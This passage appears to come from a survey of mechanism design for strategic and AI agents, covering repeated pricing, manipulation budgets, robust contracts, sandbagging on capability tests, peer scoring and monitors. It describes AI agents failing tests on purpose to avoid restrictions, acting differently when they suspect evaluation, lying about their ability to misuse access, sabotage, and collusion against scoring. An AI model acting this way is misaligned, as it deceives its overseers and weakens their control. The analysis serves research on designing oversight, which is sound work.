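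If the buyer's value varies, the seller can instead work in phases, each twice as long as the one before. It begins each phase by trying every price on a list, then charges the one that earned the most for the rest of the phase. The buyer has no reason to lie after the trials, because its responses no longer affect any price. A buyer that lies during the trials gives up real purchases, so the seller can increase the loss from lying by running more trials.

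No algorithm works against a buyer that doesn't discount the future. Amin and colleagues prove that strategic regret must grow at least in proportion to the buyer's horizon, so such a buyer can cost the seller a constant amount per round. The buyer treats a million small purchases as one large one, so the seller gains nothing from the repetition.

They argue that advertisers are usually impatient, since an advertisement for a product somebody has just looked at soon loses its value. They also cite evidence that buyers in search advertising behave strategically and that this reduces sellers' revenue. AI agents could be far more patient per round because they trade often. If an owner discounts the future by 5% a year and its agent trades once an hour, the agent's horizon is about 175,000 rounds, or 20 years. A designer can count on a much shorter horizon only if the goods lose value quickly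 or the agent may soon leave the market. For example, a 1% chance of leaving after each round reduces the horizon to at most 100 rounds.

### Reacting slowly

The seller who lowers the price in small steps gives the buyer little to gain from each refusal. Another approach is to postpone the gain. Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, analyse a designer who learns of each response only after a delay. Their argument has four steps:

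1. The agent's action can't influence the designer until D rounds later.
2. If the agent's utility in each round lies between 0 and 1, it can gain at most 1 a round from then on. The discounted total is γ^D + γ^(D+1) + ... = γ^D/(1 − γ).
3. The agent will not sacrifice more than this amount now. Its action is therefore within ε = γ^D/(1 − γ) of a best response.
4. The designer can use any learning algorithm that tolerates errors of this size.

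With a discount factor of 0.9, a delay of 66 rounds is enough to keep ε below 0.01, and halving ε takes only about seven more rounds.

In the task example, refusing 0.6 costs the agent 0.05 now and raises its earnings by 0.1 a round once the designer reacts. If the designer reacts after D rounds, the extra earnings are worth 0.1γ^D/(1 − γ), where γ is the agent's discount factor. With a delay of one round, this exceeds 0.05 for any γ above one third, as before. If γ is 0.9, a delay of 29 rounds makes the refusal unprofitable. This delay slows the search, since six offers take 174 rounds, but the agent can work at the current offer in the meantime.

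A designer setting prices can use the waiting time to repeat each price in a batch, which also averages out noise. Haghtalab and colleagues show that regret over T rounds then grows roughly as √T plus the buyer's horizon, instead of √T times the horizon. With a million rounds and a horizon of 100, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, regret would be 1,100 instead of 100,000.

Learning from approximate best responses is hard because an agent can change its behaviour completely while giving up very little. In the inspection example, the seller does better with premium goods once the platform inspects more than 50% of listings. At a rate of 50.4%, premium goods earn the seller only 0.008 more than standard goods. If ε is 0.01, a seller that wants more inspections may still list standard goods, and the platform would wrongly conclude that the switching point is above 50.4%. But the seller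 can mislead the platform only at rates between 49.5% and 50.5%, so the platform can ignore responses in that range and settle on 51%.

The designer needs to know the discount factor to choose the delay. Haghtalab and colleagues show that, in some games, including pricing, a designer who doesn't know it can run several copies of the algorithm, each with a longer delay than the last, and combine what they learn, but this weakens the guarantee.

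The agent must also believe in the delay, because if it suspects that the designer reads its responses immediately, it still has a reason to refuse. Haghtalab and colleagues imagine a third party that holds back the data, and a marketplace could have an outside auditor release its logs once a month. But the designer might then not notice for a month that an owner had replaced an agent's model.

### An agent with a limited budget for manipulation

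Delay doesn't help against an agent that values all rounds equally. *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design* (Güçlü, Bose and Başar, 2026) examines how much harm such an agent can do if it can sacrifice only a limited amount in total.

In their game, a designer and an agent each choose an amount. We can think of this as sharing a job of size θ, which only the agent knows. The designer does d, the agent does a, and the rest stays undone. Their costs in each round are

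designer: (θ − d − a)² + 2d² + βa²

agent: (θ − d − a)² + a².

Both parties know β, the weight the designer puts on the agent's effort. When β is 1, the designer does best if it does a fifth of the job and the agent does two fifths. It can achieve this by committing to do a fifth, since the agent will then choose to do half of what remains. For a job of size 10, the designer does 2 and the agent does 4, and their costs are 40 and 32 respectively. For other values of β, the designer must also make its contribution depend on the agent's.

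Since the designer doesn't know θ, it forms an estimate z and does z/5. It then sees a noisy measurement of the agent's work, a. A myopic agent does half of what remains, so if there were no noise, the designer could calculate θ exactly, as 2a + z/5.

The agent would like the designer to do the whole job, so it wants the estimate to be too high. It can raise the estimate by working harder than it would like. If it does 4.5 instead of 4, its own cost rises by 0.5 in that round, but the designer infers that the job has size 11 and increases its share to 2.2. The agent's cost then falls to 30.42 in every later round in which the estimate stays at 11. In general,

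agent's cost = 2m² + (z − 5θ)²/50,

where m is how far it departs from its myopic best response. The *manipulation budget*, C, is a limit on the expected total of 2m² over all rounds, or how much the agent can sacrifice altogether. With a budget of 100, the agent could overwork by 0.5 for 200 rounds or by 0.05 for 20,000 rounds.

### How regret depends on the budget

Güçlü and colleagues measure the designer's regret as its total extra cost compared with a designer who knows θ and faces a myopic agent. They prove that over T rounds, the lowest worst-case regret any method of estimation can achieve grows in proportion to

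max{log T, min{C, T}}.

| Manipulation budget | Growth of total regret | Average regret per round |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | log T | Falls almost as fast as 1/T |
| Proportional to √T | √T | Falls as 1/√T |
| Proportional to T | T | Doesn't fall to zero |

If the budget is zero, the agent is myopic and the designer only has to average out the noise. The designer's squared error after t observations is proportional to 1/t, and these errors add up to about log T over T rounds. If the budget is instead proportional to T, the agent can repeat the same manipulation in every round, and the designer keeps losing throughout.

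To prove this, suppose the designer's method could accurately learn the size of a job whether it was 10 or 11. An agent with a job of size 10 could then do exactly what an agent with a job of size 11 would do, which means working 0.5 more than it would like. The designer would see the same data in both cases and settle on 11. The agent would lose 0.5 a round from the extra work but save 1.58, a net gain of 1.08. It would therefore imitate the other agent rather than behave honestly, which contradicts the assumption that the designer learns both sizes accurately. The designer can't solve the problem by assuming that every agent exaggerates, because the argument applies to any method of estimation.

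The same reasoning explains why regret is proportional to the budget. An agent loses g²/2 a round by imitating a job that is larger by g. With a budget of C, it can keep this up for T rounds if g is at most √(2C/T), which is 0.2 for a budget of 200 and 10,000 rounds. The designer can't reliably distinguish jobs that are closer together than this, so its squared error is on the order of C/T per round, or C in total.

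With a budget proportional to T, the result holds even if the agent isn't perfectly rational and falls short of its best plan by a small constant amount per round. How the agent manipulates depends on its type, so manipulation can also reveal information about it, but Güçlü and colleagues prove that this can't reduce the designer's worst-case regret below the order of log T.

The designer can achieve the best possible rate with a simple running average. In the example, the designer averages 2a + z/5 over all past rounds and replaces any impossible estimate with the nearest possible one. It doesn't need to know the agent's budget.

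### Exploring first and then committing

A designer might prefer to experiment for a while and then settle on an incentive, a method called *explore-then-commit*. *Learning Against a Strategic Agent in Principal-Agent Games* (Velicheti, Bose and Başar, 2026) studies this method in the same type of game. If the agent is myopic, the designer's regret grows only as √T, so the designer can overcome its lack of information through repeated interaction, but regret may grow in proportion to T if the agent is forward-looking.

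A short period of manipulation can have a permanent effect. Suppose the designer explores for the first 100 of 10,000 rounds, and the agent with a job of size 10 imitates one with a job of size 11 during that time. The agent loses about 50 by doing this. If the designer then commits to an estimate of 11, the agent gains 1.58 in each of the remaining 9,900 rounds, or more than 15,000 in total. The designer loses 0.1 in each of these rounds, or 990 in total.

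A running average would recover from the same manipulation. Once the agent stopped, the error would shrink to 0.5 by round 200 and 0.1 by round 1,000, and the designer would lose only about 10 over the last 9,900 rounds. A designer facing forward-looking agents should therefore keep updating the estimate but give each new observation little weight.

### When manipulation helps the designer

A little manipulation can even reduce the designer's regret if the designer's estimation method is bad enough. Güçlü and colleagues give an example with β equal to 1.5 and a type of either −1 or 1. The designer uses only the latest observation and doesn't scale it up, so without manipulation its average estimate is 46% of the true value. The agent wants the estimate to be three times the true value, so its manipulation at first moves the estimate closer to the true value.

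With a budget of 0.0003 a round, the average estimate rises to about 48% of the true value and the designer's average regret falls from 0.1461 to 0.1457. With a budget of 0.01 a round, regret rises to 0.1546, because the direct harm from the agent's distorted actions outweighs the benefit of the better estimate. With β equal to 2, manipulation increases regret from the start. At best, manipulation reduces regret by only about 0.3%, and the designer would gain far more by correcting its method.

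### Agents that suspect a test

Some agents may also behave differently because they think they are being tested. Some language models write during an evaluation that they suspect a test, and their behaviour in that evaluation is then weak evidence of what they would do if they believed the situation was real.

*Imperfect Recall and AI delegation* examines in theory what happens if the designer can hide from an agent whether a task is real or a test. This uncertainty may sometimes lead an agent whose goals differ from the designer's to reveal those goals, and may also make it behave as the designer wants.

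Uncertainty can discourage manipulation in the task example too. Suppose the agent doesn't know whether the designer will use its response to set later offers. With a discount factor of 0.5, refusing 0.6 is profitable only if the agent thinks there is more than a 50% chance that the designer will use the response. With a discount factor of 0.9, a chance of 6% is enough, so the designer would have to ignore almost all of a patient agent's responses to discourage manipulation.

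## What can a designer achieve when both preferences and abilities are hidden?

The methods in earlier sections estimate what an agent wants, and most of them assume its abilities are known. But an agent can hide a preference by refusing offers it would like to accept, and hide an ability by doing badly on a test. A designer can use *robust mechanism design* to look for rules that work tolerably well for every type of agent that might turn up, instead of trying to detect what each agent is hiding.

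### Rules that work whatever agents believe

The auctioneer who halves reported values in a first-price auction relies on what the two bidders believe about each other. Suppose a bidder with a value of 0.8 learns that its rival's value is below 0.3. An honest report wins at a price of 0.4, while a report of 0.3 wins at 0.15, so the bidder lies. In a second-price auction, the bidder could not gain by lying, even with this knowledge.

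Bergemann and Morris (2012), in *An Introduction into Robust Mechanism Design*, describe a common complaint that theoretically optimal mechanisms depend on fine details a designer won't have. They start from Robert Wilson's 1987 objection that theorists assume agents' beliefs about each other are common knowledge. *Robust mechanism design* (Bergemann and Morris, 2005) examines which mechanisms work whatever those beliefs are. If the designer wants one definite outcome for each combination of types, these are the mechanisms in which no agent can gain by lying when the others are honest, whatever the others' types are. In other settings, including some where payments have to balance, a mechanism may not need to meet such a strict condition.

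### Rules for agents with unknown options

The designer may also not know everything the agent can do. Suppose an agent can write a program that is worth 100 to the designer and costs the agent 25 to write. If the designer pays a bonus of 26 for a working program, the designer keeps 74. But the agent may also have a method the designer has never heard of, which costs nothing and produces a working program 5% of the time. The agent expects to earn 1.3 from this method and only 1 from honest work, so it uses the method, and the designer's expected profit falls to 3.7.

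If the designer instead pays the agent half the value of what it produces, honest work earns the agent 50 − 25 = 25. The agent will now use another method only if that earns it at least 25. The designer keeps the other half of the value, so it can also count on at least 25.

Carroll (2015), in *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, proves that when a designer judges each contract by its worst case over all unknown actions, no other contract guarantees more than the best linear one, which pays a fixed share of output. With one known action that produces y at a cost of c, the best share is √(c/y), which is a half in the example. Kambhampati (2022), in *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem*, shows that the designer can usually guarantee more by choosing at random between linear contracts.

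The half share protects the designer, but it leaves them with 50 instead of 74 if the agent has no secret method. The guarantee assumes that output can't fall below zero. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, notes that this excludes sabotage and other actions that could severely harm the designer, and argues that we shouldn't exclude them for AI agents. Suppose a risky method has a 60% chance of producing 100 and otherwise causes damage of 1,000. Under the half share, an agent that never has to pay for damage expects 30 from this method and prefers it to honest work, while the designer expects to lose 370.

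A designer who uses a fitted model of the agent therefore earns more when the model is right, but the model can fail badly when the agent has an option that never appeared in the data. A worst-case rule doesn't require the designer to predict such options, but it only covers the kinds of surprises it was designed for. The designer can also combine the two approaches, because Carroll's guarantee depends on the actions the designer knows about. If the designer learns that the agent can write the program at a cost of 16, the designer can lower the agent's share to 40% and raise the guaranteed profit to 36.

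### When agents can hide what they can do

*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) makes ability part of the agent's type. The type specifies which actions the agent can take, how much it values each outcome, and what it knows or will learn about the world. A strong agent can imitate a weak one by failing a test on purpose, but a weak agent can't imitate a strong one because it can't solve the hard problems needed to pass.

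In their model, a report is anything the agent does that affects the rules it will later face, such as its test score, its record in a trial period or a plan it submits for approval. The designer then recommends a plan and, for each action, either sets a reward or bans the action. Finally, the agent learns more about the situation and acts.

As in the classical revelation principle, the designer loses nothing by considering only rules under which it is in the agent's interest to report its type truthfully. The agent still has to act after it reports, so the rules must also make it worthwhile to follow the recommended plan, a condition economists call *obedience*. The reported type must also be able to carry out that plan.

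A designer has to check honesty and obedience together, because an agent may gain by lying and then disobeying. Suppose a strong agent could copy a customer database, which it values at 5, and a weak agent couldn't. Agents that report being strong get a job worth 3 to them, and the designer blocks their access to the database. Agents that report being weak get a job worth 2, and the designer leaves their access open because weak agents can't copy the database. These rules pass both checks separately, since a strong agent prefers the first job to the second and can't copy the database after an honest report. But its best option is to report being weak and then copy the database, which gives it 7 in total. The designer can prevent this by blocking access after either report, and loses nothing by doing so because a weak agent couldn't have used the access.

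Bergemann and colleagues generalise this trick by banning every action that isn't in the plan for the reported type. If the list of types is finite, a linear program can then determine whether any set of rewards would make agents both honest and obedient under a given plan, but finding the best plan is harder.

### A charge that corrects a known bias

Most of their applications use one simple model. Let θ be the right action in the circumstances, such as the right amount of stock to order. Only the agent sees θ. If the agent chooses a, the designer loses (a − θ)² and the agent loses (a − θ − b)², where b is the agent's *bias*, so an agent left alone chooses θ + b.

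Suppose the designer knows b and charges the agent 2b per unit of a. The agent then minimises

(a − θ − b)² + 2ba.

The slope of this expression is 2(a − θ − b) + 2b = 2(a − θ), which is zero when a = θ. The agent therefore does exactly what the designer wants, although the designer never learns θ. This works because the bias is the same for every θ.

It fails if the designer doesn't know the bias. Suppose b is equally likely to be +1 or −1.

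| Charge per unit | Action if b = +1 | Action if b = −1 | Designer's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | θ | θ − 2 | 2 |
| 0 | θ + 1 | θ − 1 | 1 |
| −2 (a subsidy) | θ + 2 | θ | 2 |

Any charge moves both actions by the same amount, so it can correct the average bias but not the spread around it. Here the average bias is already zero, so the designer can do no better than charge nothing.

Asking the agent for its bias doesn't help either. Suppose θ averages 0.5 and the designer offers a choice between the charge of 2 and the subsidy of 2. No single fixed fee on the subsidy would lead both types of agent to choose the right option. An agent with b = +1 has an average total loss of 2 under the charge and −4 under the subsidy, so it would choose the charge only if the subsidy came with a fee of at least 6. An agent with b = −1 has an average total loss of −2 under the charge and 0 under the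 subsidy, so it would choose the subsidy only if the designer paid it at least 2.

### Agents that fail tests on purpose

Bergemann and colleagues quote policies from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI under which a model's capability test results affect how the company may release it. If a high score leads to tighter restrictions, a model that foresees this has a reason to underperform, or *sandbag*. They cite studies in which models sandbagged after reading that a high score would lead to restrictions or the removal of their knowledge.

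In this analysis, θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, biases are never negative, and an agent's ability is the highest action it can take. The designer can't set charges but can cap the agent's action, as with a spending limit. The cap can depend on the test score. A cap restrains a biased agent but also stops it from responding fully when θ is high. If the designer knows the bias b, the best cap is 1 − b. For a bias of 0.25, a cap of 0.75 reduces the designer's average loss from 0.063 to 0.042.

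Whether tests help depends on how bias varies with ability. In the following examples, the weaker agent can reach 0.8 and the stronger agent 1.

| | Weaker agent's bias | Stronger agent's bias | Ideal cap for weaker agent | Ideal cap for stronger agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abler agents are less biased | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Abler agents are more biased | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

In the first case, the stronger agent has no reason to underperform, because a low score would lower its cap. The weaker agent would like the higher cap but can't pass the test. The designer does as well as if it could see each agent's bias directly.

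In the second case, the stronger agent would fail the test on purpose to get a cap of 0.8 instead of 0.6, so the designer can only use caps that stay level or rise with the score. The best choice is to give everyone the same cap, which is about 0.71 if the two agents are equally common. The test is then useless, because the designer would choose the same cap without it.

If bias rises with ability and then falls, the designer should give agents in a middle range the same cap and loosen it only for those that prove they are very able.

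These results imply that if a company is right to tighten restrictions as models' scores rise, those restrictions give abler models a reason to hide their ability. The company would then need tests that are hard to fail on purpose. Bergemann and colleagues mention one possible technique, adding a little noise to a model to bring out abilities it is concealing. A designer also has to measure how bias changes with ability to know which case it faces, and sandbagging makes that harder.

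### Average bias and uncertainty about bias

Training can lower an agent's average bias, but the designer may remain uncertain about the bias of the agent it ends up with. Bergemann and colleagues compare the two using agents that can all take any action. If the designer lets the agent act freely, its average loss is m² + s², where m is the average bias and s² is the variance. If no possible bias is too large, the best policy is a single cap at

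1 − √(m² + s²).

The best cap is therefore 0.7 whether the bias is known to be 0.3 or is uncertain, with a mean of 0.24 and a standard deviation of 0.18. If the uncertain bias is equally likely to be 0.06 or 0.42, however, the designer's average loss is 0.047, compared with 0.054 for the known bias. The cap restrains the more biased agent while leaving the less biased one almost free.

Reducing uncertainty usually helps the designer more when the average bias is small. When the standard deviation falls from 0.1 to zero, the designer's loss falls by 0.0068 if the average bias is 0.1, but only by 0.0009 if it is 0.3. A designer gives a well-aligned agent more freedom, so it gains more from knowing how the agent will use that freedom.

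When the average bias is larger still, less variance can increase the loss. This result compares training methods that produce different ranges of bias. It doesn't mean that learning a particular agent's bias can hurt the designer, who can ignore the information. Bergemann and colleagues call low variance "interpretability", but tools for inspecting a trained model provide information about that model's bias without moving it towards the average.

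### Scoring agents against their peers

A designer that can't check an agent's report may be able to compare it with another agent's. Suppose two agents each examine a proposed software update. If the update is safe, both find reassuring evidence. If it is unsafe, exactly one finds a warning sign and the other still finds reassuring evidence. Safe and unsafe updates are equally common. The designer wants the agents to install only safe updates, but both agents would rather install every update.

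An agent that finds reassurance thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the other did too. An agent that finds a warning is certain that the other found reassurance. The designer can treat each report as a prediction of the other agent's report and score its accuracy:

score = 2 × (probability given to the other's actual report) − (sum of the squared probabilities).

| | Other reports reassurance | Other reports a warning |
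|---|---|---|
| Agent reports reassurance | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| Agent reports a warning | 1 | −1 |

If the other agent is honest, an agent with reassuring evidence expects 5/9 from an honest report and 1/3 from a false one. An agent with a warning expects 1 from an honest report and 7/9 from a false one, so honesty is better by 2/9 in both cases. The designer also cancels each agent's gain from installing the update and bans every action except the one the reports call for.

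Bergemann and colleagues prove that this method can implement any feasible plan if the score has enough weight and agents of different types always make different predictions about their peers. It can reveal preferences and abilities as well as evidence. They also cite experiments by Qiu, Carroll and Allen in which a related method recovered most of the accuracy that language models had lost when trained to deceive.

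Honest reporting is not the only equilibrium, however. In the example, one agent could always report a warning and the other always report reassurance. Neither would gain by changing its report alone, but the designer would learn nothing and the agents would never install an update. Bergemann and colleagues leave ruling out such equilibria, and collusion more generally, to future work.

Peer scoring is also weak against small lies. Tian (2026), in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, considers types that vary continuously. If an agent understates its type by a small amount h, it may gain in proportion to h, while its expected score falls only in proportion to h². For example, if the gain is 0.1h and the loss is 100h², the agent benefits from any lie smaller than 0.001. Giving the score more weight lowers this threshold but can't reduce it to zero.

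### Making agents' rewards depend on each other

Rewards that depend on how much agents' actions differ can correct biases that no single charge could. Suppose two agents both see θ. One has a bias of +1 and the other −1, but the designer doesn't know which is which. If they act freely, they choose θ + 1 and θ − 1, and the designer loses 2 in total.

Now suppose each agent receives a penalty of 4.5 times the square of the difference between the two agents' actions. The agent with a bias of +1 chooses θ + 0.1 and the other chooses θ − 0.1. Each agent balances its own bias against the penalty, and because the biases are opposite, both actions end up close to the right answer, θ. The designer's loss falls to 0.02, and a heavier penalty would bring it closer to zero.

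The biases don't have to be equal and opposite, as long as one always falls as the other rises, both can be zero together, and the designer knows the exact relationship. The difference between the actions reveals both biases, and the designer can build the corrections into the rewards in advance. Bergemann and colleagues leave open what to do if the biases aren't linked in this way. For example, if both agents had a bias of +1, they would both choose θ + 1 and receive no penalty. Models from the same developer may well share a bias, so a designer shouldn't take their agreement as evidence that they are right.

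The designer can also use a monitor, such as a weaker model that can read the agent's reasoning and detect its bias but can't do the work itself. If the monitor sets the charge, it will steer the agent towards the action the monitor prefers, θ + w, where w is the monitor's bias, and the designer will lose w². Bergemann and colleagues show how to remove this loss without knowing w. The designer gives the monitor a list of charges, one for each bias the agent might have, and adds two extreme actions that tempt the agent only if the monitor picks the wrong charge. The monitor dislikes those actions so much that it picks the right charge.

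This assumes the monitor never makes a mistake. Suppose the extreme actions are at 1.6 and −0.6, far enough out for any monitor bias up to 0.1. If the monitor underestimates the agent's bias by 0.1, the agent takes an extreme action 10% of the time. The designer's average loss is then about 0.05, compared with 0.01 without the extreme actions.

### Commitment, costly rewards and mistaken beliefs

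All these mechanisms require the designer to keep its promises. This is easy when abler agents are less biased, because the designer would have chosen the promised caps anyway. When abler agents are more biased, the designer must promise to ignore high scores. If a strong agent trusts this promise and does its best in the test, the designer will be tempted to cut the agent's cap from 0.71 to 0.6. An agent that expects this will underperform in the test, as with the ratchet effect.

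Bergemann and colleagues also assume that rewards cost the designer nothing and have no upper limit. That is reasonable for the numerical rewards a developer uses in training, but not for a marketplace that has to pay other companies' agents money. Peer scoring can require very large stakes. Suppose one type of agent thinks there is a 70% chance that its peer will report reassurance, and another thinks the chance is 69%. If one type could gain 1 by imitating the other, the designer would have to multiply the score by 5,000 to deter it. An honest agent's reward would then vary by about 4,000 depending on its peer's report.

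Peer scoring also depends on the agents' beliefs, which robust mechanism design tries to avoid. In the software example, the designer assumes that an agent with reassuring evidence believes there is a two-thirds chance that its peer has reassuring evidence too. If the agent puts that chance above 83%, it does better to report a warning. Bergemann and Morris describe a related 2004 result by Zvika Neeman, which shows that methods of this kind can't extract everything a designer wants when agents with the same beliefs about others have different preferences. Bergemann and colleagues present peer scoring as a benchmark and suggest looking for mechanisms that depend less on the details of beliefs.

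These results are theorems about deliberately simple models, and they assume that an agent has stable preferences, at least under a given prompt. The tests of language models described earlier only partly support this assumption.

### Rules that change as the relationship continues

Real agents usually do many tasks, and a designer can change their permissions as it learns about them. Tian extends the theory to this setting, where an agent's preferences and abilities can change over time, its actions may stay hidden, and earlier results can affect later rewards and permissions. Each time the agent reports, it therefore considers both its immediate payoff and the rules it will face later. The designer again needs to consider only mechanisms that make honesty and obedience worthwhile, but they must now do so after every possible history.

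One application gives a reason to grant autonomy in stages. Suppose an agent privately knows its type, which is how much it values control over a task. If the designer gives more control to agents that report a low value, other agents are more tempted to understate theirs, and the designer has to pay them more to be honest. The designer therefore gives agents with low values less control than it would if it could see their types. This restriction shrinks over time because an agent's initial type becomes less relevant as its type changes. If half of any initial difference carries over from one period to the next, the restriction also halves each period. The agent's actual control may still go up and down, because its type keeps changing and the designer may not be able to offer strong enough incentives.

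Tian also shows how using test results more often can make them less informative. An agent with ability η chooses a score a, which can't exceed η, and underperforming costs it (η − a)²/2. With probability ω the designer sees the score, and each extra point then lowers the agent's chance of later deployment by ν. If the agent values deployment at B and has a discount factor of δ, its best score is

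a = η − δBων,

or zero if this is negative. Say η is 0.9, δ is 0.9, B is 1 and ν is 0.5. If the designer always uses the score, the agent scores 0.45. If it uses the score a fifth of the time, the agent scores 0.81. A designer that knew δ and B exactly could use every score and simply add 0.45 back, but how much the agent values future deployment is one of the things it may be hiding.

The prospect of future work can also encourage good performance. In another of Tian's examples, two agents compete for a later job that is worth B to each of them, discounted by a factor of δ. Effort of a reduces an agent's payoff by a²/2, and each extra unit of effort raises its chance of getting the job by μ. Both agents then choose an effort of δBμ, although the designer pays them nothing for the current task. If δ is 0.9, B is 1 and μ is 0.4, each agent's effort is 0.36. This version assumes that the designer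 can observe effort and that both agents value the job equally. If they value it half as much as the designer thinks, they will make half the effort the designer expects.
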